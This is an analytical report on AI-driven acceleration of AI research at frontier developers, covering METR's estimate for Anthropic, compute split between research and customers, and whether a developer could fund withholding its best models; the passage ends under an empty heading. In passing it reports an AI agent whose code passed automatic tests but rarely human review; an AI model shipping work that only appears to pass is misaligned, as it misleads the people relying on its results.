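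The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

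By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, and no task that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The rise is probably too large to be just an artefact of the ratings, but the exact level is less reliable because Anthropic's own model gathered and graded the evidence. A count of tasks also doesn't measure how much each one contributed to a better model.

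Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The company also said that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This increase in code does not mean that Anthropic's research became 45 times as fast.

Output of this kind can grow faster than progress for several reasons. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% of the time, so the researcher can do about 1.8 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the researcher's output would at most double. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, the amount of useful code can at most double, so any larger increase must include code that adds nothing.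 Faster coding also lets a team test more ideas without increasing the share that turn out to be good.

AI also changes which tasks people think are worth doing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader of the blog raised a similar objection to measuring the share of work that AI does. Suppose a team completes 74 tasks a month and gives AI another 26 that were never worth a person's time. AI then does 26% of the work, but the important research goes no faster. If AI instead took over 26 of every 100 tasks that people had been doing, and they spent the time saved on the rest, AI would again do 26% of the work, but output would rise by about 35%.

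Controlled trials avoid some of these problems by timing people on the same kind of work with and without AI. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish real tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. METR also gave an AI agent a few of the tasks to do alone. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

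That result reflects early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up. But the trial can no longer measure by how much, because many developers don't want to work without AI. If they withhold the tasks where AI helps them most, the trial underestimates the benefit. The trial also took place outside the frontier AI companies, whose staff have stronger models and far more compute.

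Staff surveys cover the right people but rely on their impressions. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey in which employees reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, an early version of that model. METR (2026) found that the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed, which is another reason for caution.

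### How fast the models are improving

The alternative is to measure how quickly the models improve and then work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI. METR used this approach to estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

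The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train for than open-ended work.

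The acceleration was harder to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, could explain their scores. Results from the recent internal models rule out that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Faster AI progress does not by itself prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had already begun to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater emphasis on training by trial and error. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the doubling it found comes on top of that earlier acceleration. METR is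 confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the later acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

The public cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's public account had been more modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

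In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Because training compute keeps growing at its old rate, she calculates that software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes the Cobb–Douglas form with labour and experiment compute equally important, so she squares that range and finds that labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises the present figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

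Other conversions give very different results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the benefit it was then seeing, or about 40 times normal productivity if that benefit was fourfold. Depending on the conversion, the same survey answer can imply that the pace of AI progress has nearly doubled or that it has barely changed. Much of the disagreement is about how far extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

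METR's estimate is some evidence on that dispute. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then AI alone has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Software accounts for half of normal progress, so it would have to be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. An elasticity of 0.5 would impose a ceiling of 2, so labour and compute would have to be easier to substitute for each other than that elasticity implies, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew unusually fast. But at the low end of METR's range, overall progress is only 1.3 times its old rate. Software would then be improving about 1.6 times as fast even if AI caused all of the acceleration, which is below the ceiling.

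None of this requires AI that can replace a researcher. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). Developers are still some way from the fully automated loop in Eth and Davidson's model, and people are still involved in every cycle. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders still cannot tell how much the company's research depends on a growing supply of chips.

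## How a developer divides computing power between research and customers

A developer that wants more compute for research can rent more chips or serve fewer customers, but only serving fewer customers limits sales. In the strong version of the scenario, developers choose research over customers for years, so how they have divided their compute so far is some of the best evidence for or against that version.

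### Spending on research and on customers

OpenAI has the longest public record. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference for customers, so research made up 74% of the total. The numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. If the period was three years, total research compute rises to $6 billion and its share to 77%. The estimate leaves out Microsoft's spending to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

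In 2024, only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to the final training runs that produced models for sale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their finances before listing in Hong Kong, and found 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, measuring a developer's research by the size of its published training runs misses most of it.

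The table shows how much each developer spent on research and on serving customers, according to Epoch AI.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
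| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The share of OpenAI's computing power that went to research fell in 2025, even though the company's research spending rose by more than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split as roughly even. OpenAI's leaked accounts, first reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, suggest a somewhat higher share for research. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists $17.2 billion of payments to Microsoft, of which OpenAI booked $10.59 billion, or 62%, as research and development. Some of that money may have bought things other than compute, since the payments to Microsoft alone exceed the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's whole cloud bill.

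OpenAI's accounts show spending shifting toward customers, the same direction Epoch AI reports. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's research and development expense grew about 2.5 times between 2024 and 2025, from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, while the cost of providing its products grew 2.8 times, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

Anthropic's split is less certain. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion from a news report on the company's training costs and calculated the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Both numbers date from December 2025 and are based on what the report called optimistic projections.

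None of these estimates specifies how to classify a developer's own use of its models. Claude's work for Anthropic's researchers probably counts as research. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference spending from the cost of making sales, which should exclude work for the company's own staff. Research and inference also add up to the full $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute, leaving no third category. For OpenAI, Epoch AI describes inference as serving the company's users. If internal use does count as research, a developer's research share would rise when it moved chips from customers to research agents, but would stay the same when it cut back on experiments to make room for agents.

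### The figures for 2026

Spending has grown so quickly that the 2025 splits may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Sacra, which researches technology companies, reports a projection that OpenAI's inference costs would rise from $8.4 billion to $14.1 billion. These figures would leave about $36 billion for everything else, and research would be back above 70% of the total.

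That would be the clearest sign so far of a developer favouring research. But the evidence is weak, because the two numbers come from different sources and the $50 billion may include capacity that OpenAI pays for before it can use it. The inference projection may also be too low, since OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 35% between the start of July and the middle of August. Even if the projection is right, spending on inference for customers would rise by two-thirds.

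Anthropic seems to have moved the other way, toward customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The $5.6 billion covers both research and customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for each dollar of sales. At that rate, serving customers in the second quarter would have cost about $7 billion, more than its whole compute bill, so the cost per dollar of sales must have fallen. If it fell to 19 cents, research kept its 60% share of compute spending. If it fell only to 30 cents, research's share dropped to 38%. Unless Anthropic's margins improved enormously in six months, customers were getting a larger share of its compute than the year before.

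Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion by the third quarter, according to Sacra, and its revenue had fallen from 2.08 to 1.72 times compute costs. More research could cause such a decline, but Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which it bought when it could have diverted chips from serving customers.

### When the next chip should go to research

A developer gains by moving computing power from serving customers to research as long as the next unit moved would add more to its future profits than it earns from customers now. Future profits count for less than present ones because the research may fail, a competitor may copy the result, and the developer has to pay its bills in the meantime.

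Suppose a developer rents 100 blocks of chips at $1 million a week each. It does the most valuable jobs first, so each extra block is worth less than the one before. For simplicity, assume the last block serving customers earns $50 million divided by the number of blocks serving them. The last research block adds future profits worth $50 million today, divided by the number of research blocks. The developer then does best with 50 blocks in each use, because the last block in each is worth $1 million, the same as its rent.

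Suppose research agents improve until each research block is worth twice as much as before. The fiftieth research block is then worth $2 million, while the fiftieth customer block still earns $1 million. The effect on customers depends on the supply of chips.

| Situation | Research blocks | Customer blocks | Value of the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | $1 million |
| Research worth double, more chips at the old price | 100 | 50 | $1 million |
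| Research worth double, no more chips | 67 | 33 | $1.5 million |
| Research and customer use both worth double, no more chips | 50 | 50 | $2 million |

If the developer can rent more chips at the old price, it rents 50 more and uses them all for research. The customers' share of its compute falls from a half to a third, but they get as much as before. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the developer is diverting compute from customers, unless the amount they get also falls or at least grows much more slowly than demand.

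With no chips to rent, the developer moves about 17 blocks from customers to research. It gives up roughly $20 million a week in earnings for research that it values at $29 million. Customers would notice higher prices, tighter usage limits or a smaller model. The developer would pay up to $1.5 million a week for another block. If chips are short across the whole industry, the leading developers bid up the rent to that level, and each ends up with the same 67 and 33 blocks, even though any one of them could still rent as many chips as it liked at that rent.

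The last row shows why better AI does not automatically shift compute to research. A model that is better at research is usually better at work for customers too, and if both uses double in value, the split returns to even. Compute shifts to research only when AI's usefulness for AI research grows faster than its usefulness for everything else. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, deliberately causes this shift by training its models for AI research above all. Under the example's assumptions, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would leave customers a tenth of them only if research blocks were worth nine times as much as the same number of customer blocks.

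The dispute over whether experiments limit the research loop also matters to how a developer divides its computing power. If AI supplies plenty of researchers but there are too few chips to test their ideas, each chip available for testing becomes more valuable. A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the loop but also give the developer a stronger reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

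### Whether developers can simply buy more

Developers could still buy a great deal of compute in 2026, but at rising prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used between 20% and 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the total was probably still under half with the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included. Recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller developers and other users accounted for the rest. By May 2026, the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

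SpaceX found that some of its chips were worth more to other companies. It owns xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that this took away about a fifth of SpaceXAI's capacity. From October SpaceX also rented 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month. If these are current Nvidia models, as Epoch AI assumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Typical long contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. Different terms may explain part of the gap, but a threefold difference suggests that Google badly wanted chips it could use soon.

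The time needed to add compute is the harder constraint. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to use, and a new data centre takes longer. A developer can buy more compute over a few years, but over a few weeks it has only what is already running. In a fast takeoff, the important decisions would come within weeks or months of each other. A developer whose research suddenly became ten times as valuable could only get more compute immediately by outbidding other users or cutting off its own customers. How a developer divides compute in calm years is therefore weak evidence of how it would divide it in a fast takeoff.

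Developers may also run out of compute to buy. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply of new chips, and continuing to quadruple it each year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year.

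A developer cannot switch all the compute that serves its customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not control how they are used.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues also asked their 25 interviewees what companies would do with AI capable of speeding up AI research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research were more divided. Ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company.

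| Reason raised | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is limited and research needs it | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could misuse, copy or steal the capability | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
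| Outside customers can do more with the model | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

The counts measure how often each reason came up, so someone who mentioned the need for revenue may still have expected companies to keep their models to themselves. Some of the reasons fit an outcome between the two extremes. One doctoral student expected developers to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly because the large one would cost too much to run for the public.

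A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything other than compute, including its whole staff. At a ratio of ten to one, $290 million of compute, about 4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the year, could replace all of that spending. Saving salaries therefore could never justify diverting a large part of a developer's chips to research. The case for doing so depends on AI doing far more research than the staff ever did, and on that extra research still being valuable after the obvious ideas have been tried.

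Company and academic researchers disagreed about how soon developers would face this choice. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Someone who doesn't expect AI to automate research has little reason to think that research will outbid customers for computing power. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had seen from inside the companies that earlier objections were wrong, and academics described a culture in which such predictions can damage a reputation. Some participants added that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies also need to impress investors.

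The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Of the 182 people invited, 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Ten were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and others because they had published on self-improving AI. The first author alone sorted the reasons into categories, and Claude classified each person's overall position from the transcripts. The interviews took place before the large jump in Anthropic's sales in 2026, which changed what a developer would lose by turning customers away.

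### The value of broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader case against diversion in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, arguing that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less from automating research. If they are right, a developer with a very capable model should want to sell it as widely as it can.

The size of the two markets supports their view. A model that does only AI research replaces or multiplies the work of a few thousand people at each company, while a developer selling a model that does office work competes for wages worth trillions of dollars a year. A researcher at a frontier company made a similar point, telling Field and colleagues that developers know very little about any field except AI and have "vast incentives" to trade with people who know other fields. A hospital or an engineering firm can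 find uses for a model that the developer would never think of, and will pay for them.

Recent sales have also raised the revenue a developer gives up when it uses compute for research. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $1.67 for each dollar of compute that served customers. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $1.72 for each dollar of all its compute, including the part that earned nothing directly, so revenue per dollar of compute that served customers must have been even higher. These are averages, and the least profitable customers bring in less. But a research manager at Anthropic who wants chips that now serve customers has to promise a higher return on them than a year ago.

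Erdil and Barnett compare research with automation as if a developer had to choose one permanently, which weakens their argument. AI research is valuable to a developer mainly because it leads to a model that can automate more work later. A better model is worth more when the eventual market is larger, so the value of broad automation raises the value of research too. Their argument is a stronger objection to keeping models for internal use forever than to neglecting customers for a year to reach a much larger market afterward.

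The appeal of such a year depends on how fast research pays off. Suppose a developer could earn $50 billion a year by selling all its computing power, or could stop selling for a year and use that power to speed up the arrival of a model that would earn $500 billion a year. Giving up the $50 billion makes sense if the better model arrives more than about five weeks sooner. At an ordinary pace of research, extra compute might not save even five weeks, because developers already spend so much on research and returns to any one input diminish quickly. Once AI does most of the research, extra compute might save much more time. A developer could therefore have good reason to sell in 2026 and withhold a year or two later, even if its aims stay the same.

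Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That gives Anthropic a reason to spend heavily on research, though it has so far done so while selling more than ever.

### How competition can favour withholding

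Competition pushes developers to release their models, but it was also the reason interviewees gave most often for secrecy. AI research is unusual because a developer's rivals are among those who could gain most from its product. If a new model makes researchers twice as productive and everyone can buy it, the developer keeps only the lead it gained by having the model first. It could try to refuse sales only to rivals, but they could still get access through other companies or their employees' personal accounts.

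Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that a developer's best strategy depends on how far it is ahead of its competitors. A developer with a large lead can sell access to its model at a high markup. Developers with equally good models cannot charge much for access, so they compete on the products they build on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, as the article judged OpenAI and Anthropic to have at the time, might do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build software that competitors with older models can't match. Software companies that now rent the model would then be competing with the developer.

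The article admits that this would wreck the revenue developers earn from selling access, just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who rejects the idea and says he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Another problem is that a narrow lead doesn't last. If a rival will have an equally good model in two months, the leader has only that long to build a product, find customers and make it hard for them to leave. AI that writes software very quickly has made doing all this in two months more realistic, but customers still take time to switch.

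Even if developers followed this strategy, it would not produce the strong version of the scenario. Finished products need inference and people pay for them, so revenue would continue, and GDP would include whatever the products were worth to consumers. The economic effect would be smaller and later than with open sales, because outsiders would lose direct access to the best model and could not put it to uses the developer never thought of.

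The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* goes further and predicts that developers will start their own businesses in fields such as financial trading and drug discovery. It argues that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could earn $100 million from an insight, two firms would earn $50 million between them, or $25 million each, and ten firms would earn $1 million each. By this reasoning, a developer that sold a model that produced such insights to nine trading firms would destroy most of the model's value for trading.

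Keeping a model secret works for trading because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. This doesn't carry over to most of the economy, where a model that helps one hospital is worth no less after a second hospital buys it. The trading industry is also limited in size. The essay puts its net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, only about three times Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. But trading is one business in which a developer could earn a great deal from a secret model without giving customers any access to it, while producing few goods or services that anyone could count.

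## Whether a developer can pay for research without selling its best model

A developer that moves chips from customers to research still has to pay for the chips. Anthropic's accounts give the best public evidence of how long a developer could keep paying. On 26 October 2026 the company filed a prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its amendments set out what Anthropic earns, spends and has promised to pay.

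### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, that the company spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue that quarter, down from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025. In early 2025, sales covered 40% of the compute bill and investors paid the rest. If Anthropic had stopped selling in mid-2026, it would have given up revenue equal to about twice its compute bill.

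The company also has far more money in reserve, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Nearly all of that came from investors, who had put in $141.1 billion, while the business generated $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which can turn into shares. Their value rose with the company's, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

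Anthropic has also promised to buy a great deal of compute. Press reports give very different totals because they cover different contracts as of different dates.

- **$542–567 billion.** Forlini adds $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting one to 20 years, to $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
- **$750 billion.** Parekh took this total from a draft of the prospectus. It includes up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic was still negotiating.
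- **About $800 billion.** Parekh's total for the filed version adds up the deals with each supplier, including about $161 billion of five-year leases, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, for Google's AI chips.
- **$895.4 billion.** Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports this figure from the amendment of 2 November. It covers purchase commitments and leases up to that date, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure.

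Forlini separately lists $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic, which may explain part of the gap between the two readings of the October filing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), even the largest total leaves out another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, which would bring it to more than a trillion dollars.

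### How long the cash would last

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating costs were $10.6 billion in the second quarter. If the company had stopped all sales at the end of June 2026 and used its chips only for research, $131.7 billion would have covered costs at that rate for 12.4 quarters, or about three years.

But a frontier developer's costs keep rising. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year. If Anthropic's compute costs keep quadrupling every year, they rise by 41% a quarter. With other costs fixed at $5 billion, compute costs $7.9 billion in the first quarter without sales, $22.4 billion in the fourth and $31.7 billion in the fifth. The cash runs out after about 16 months.

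The same calculation works for a developer that keeps selling something.

| Sales after June 2026 | Costs stay at second-quarter level | Compute costs quadruple each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 16 months |
| Half the second-quarter level | 6.9 years | 18 months |
| Same as the second quarter | No shortfall | 20 months |

With compute costs quadrupling, Anthropic's money would last only four months longer if it kept all of its second-quarter sales than if it had none. The company needs growing sales to pay for growing compute, so steady income from an old model is not enough. If it stopped adding chips, however, that income would cover its costs indefinitely.

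Steady income is an optimistic assumption, because customers leave when competitors offer something better. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though the company was releasing new models. A company that released none would probably have to cut prices more.

The test counts shares given to staff as a cost, although they use no cash. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 19% for the second quarter, which excludes this pay. On that basis, costs were about $9.4 billion, and the estimate rises from three years to three and a half. The test also leaves out what a company with no customers could save by cutting its sales and support staff.

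Anthropic could not hold its costs at the second-quarter level without breaking, reselling or renegotiating some of its contracts. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895.4 billion in contracts comes to about $45 billion a year, slightly more than all of Anthropic's operating costs at the second-quarter rate. Many of the contracts are much shorter than 20 years, so large payments fall due sooner. Some are easier to leave than others. The investment blog inter.capital notes that either side can end Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice.

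Anthropic has raised more money since June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. Almost all of the money went to Anthropic, because existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic already had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, which brings the total to roughly $225 billion before fees.

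Costs had also risen, to $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, they were $15.5 billion, of which $9.9 billion was for compute. Repeating the test from the end of September gives about three and a half years if costs stay level, and again about 16 months if compute costs quadruple each year. The share sale and the credit line only offset one quarter's increase in costs.

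A developer with enough money for sixteen months couldn't withhold its models through years of ordinary progress. It could last through the takeoff in *AI 2027*, which takes less than a year from the first generation of models that OpenBrain withholds. If software alone can keep the research loop accelerating, the developer doesn't need to keep buying chips, and its money lasts closer to three years, provided it can get out of enough contracts. A shortage of money is therefore a strong objection to a slow takeoff in which the developer withholds its models, but a weak objection to a fast one.

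### Investors pay because they expect sales

Developers have relied on outside money for research even while selling everything they could. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to work out whether OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back what it cost to develop. They took all of OpenAI's sales, about $6 billion, from the four months in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, and subtracted about $4 billion for inference. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release.

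The comparison is rough, because some of that research will also help later models, and nobody can say exactly which work belongs to GPT-5. But the short life of each model is a problem for a developer. Sevilla and colleagues say that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months. A developer that uses a model internally for half a year before selling it may lose most of the months in which it could have charged a high price.

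Investors accept such losses when they expect large profits later. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of Uber, which lost a total of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. But Uber's investors could see its customer numbers growing throughout, while a developer that withheld its best model would have to ask for money without that evidence.

Lenders depend on a developer's revenue more than shareholders do, since they gain nothing extra if the company does very well. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that funds Anthropic's expansion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic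 stops paying.

Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are used, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults and selling the equipment doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the backed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without backing. Broadcom's backing accounts for at most that 2.75-point difference, because the unbacked lenders also get repaid last, which is itself a reason to charge more interest.

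Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The loans for chips and buildings both depend on Anthropic being able to pay rent for years.

A developer that stopped selling could probably afford higher interest rates. Paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% on $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year, about 4% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But lenders might refuse to lend at all, or Broadcom and Google might decline to back new deals. Anthropic could lose funding this way long before it ran out of cash. It could keep using its existing chips until then, but it would struggle to keep quadrupling its compute.

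A developer with an extraordinary unreleased model might still be able to borrow by showing it to lenders privately and promising to sell it later. Anthropic's lenders were also judging future sales. The company announced its expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and arranged much of the debt before sales took off in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, but its evidence comes from a developer that was selling its models and had the backing of two rich suppliers. Nobody has tested whether lenders would accept a promise of sales from a developer that was turning customers away.

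Compute providers already find it harder to raise money than that conclusion suggests. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the main bottleneck in building data centres, which cost up to $50 billion a gigawatt. Such companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars because they expected demand to grow fast. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, thinks their shares fell likely in part because Anthropic's growth slowed, along with rising interest rates. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was still up by 45% at the time, so if Blodget is right, a deliberate halt in sales would do much more damage.

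Money from shareholders is safer, because the company never has to pay it back. The new shareholders would also find it hard to force Anthropic to sell a model, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Buyers had some warning from the amended prospectus, which states that Anthropic may "imminently" reach its own policy's threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. They still paid $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and was above the $70–78 range in Anthropic's last amendment, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Such a valuation makes sense only if they expect enormous profits eventually, so although Anthropic could spend the money it already has without their consent, it might not be able to raise more.

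### Other ways of paying

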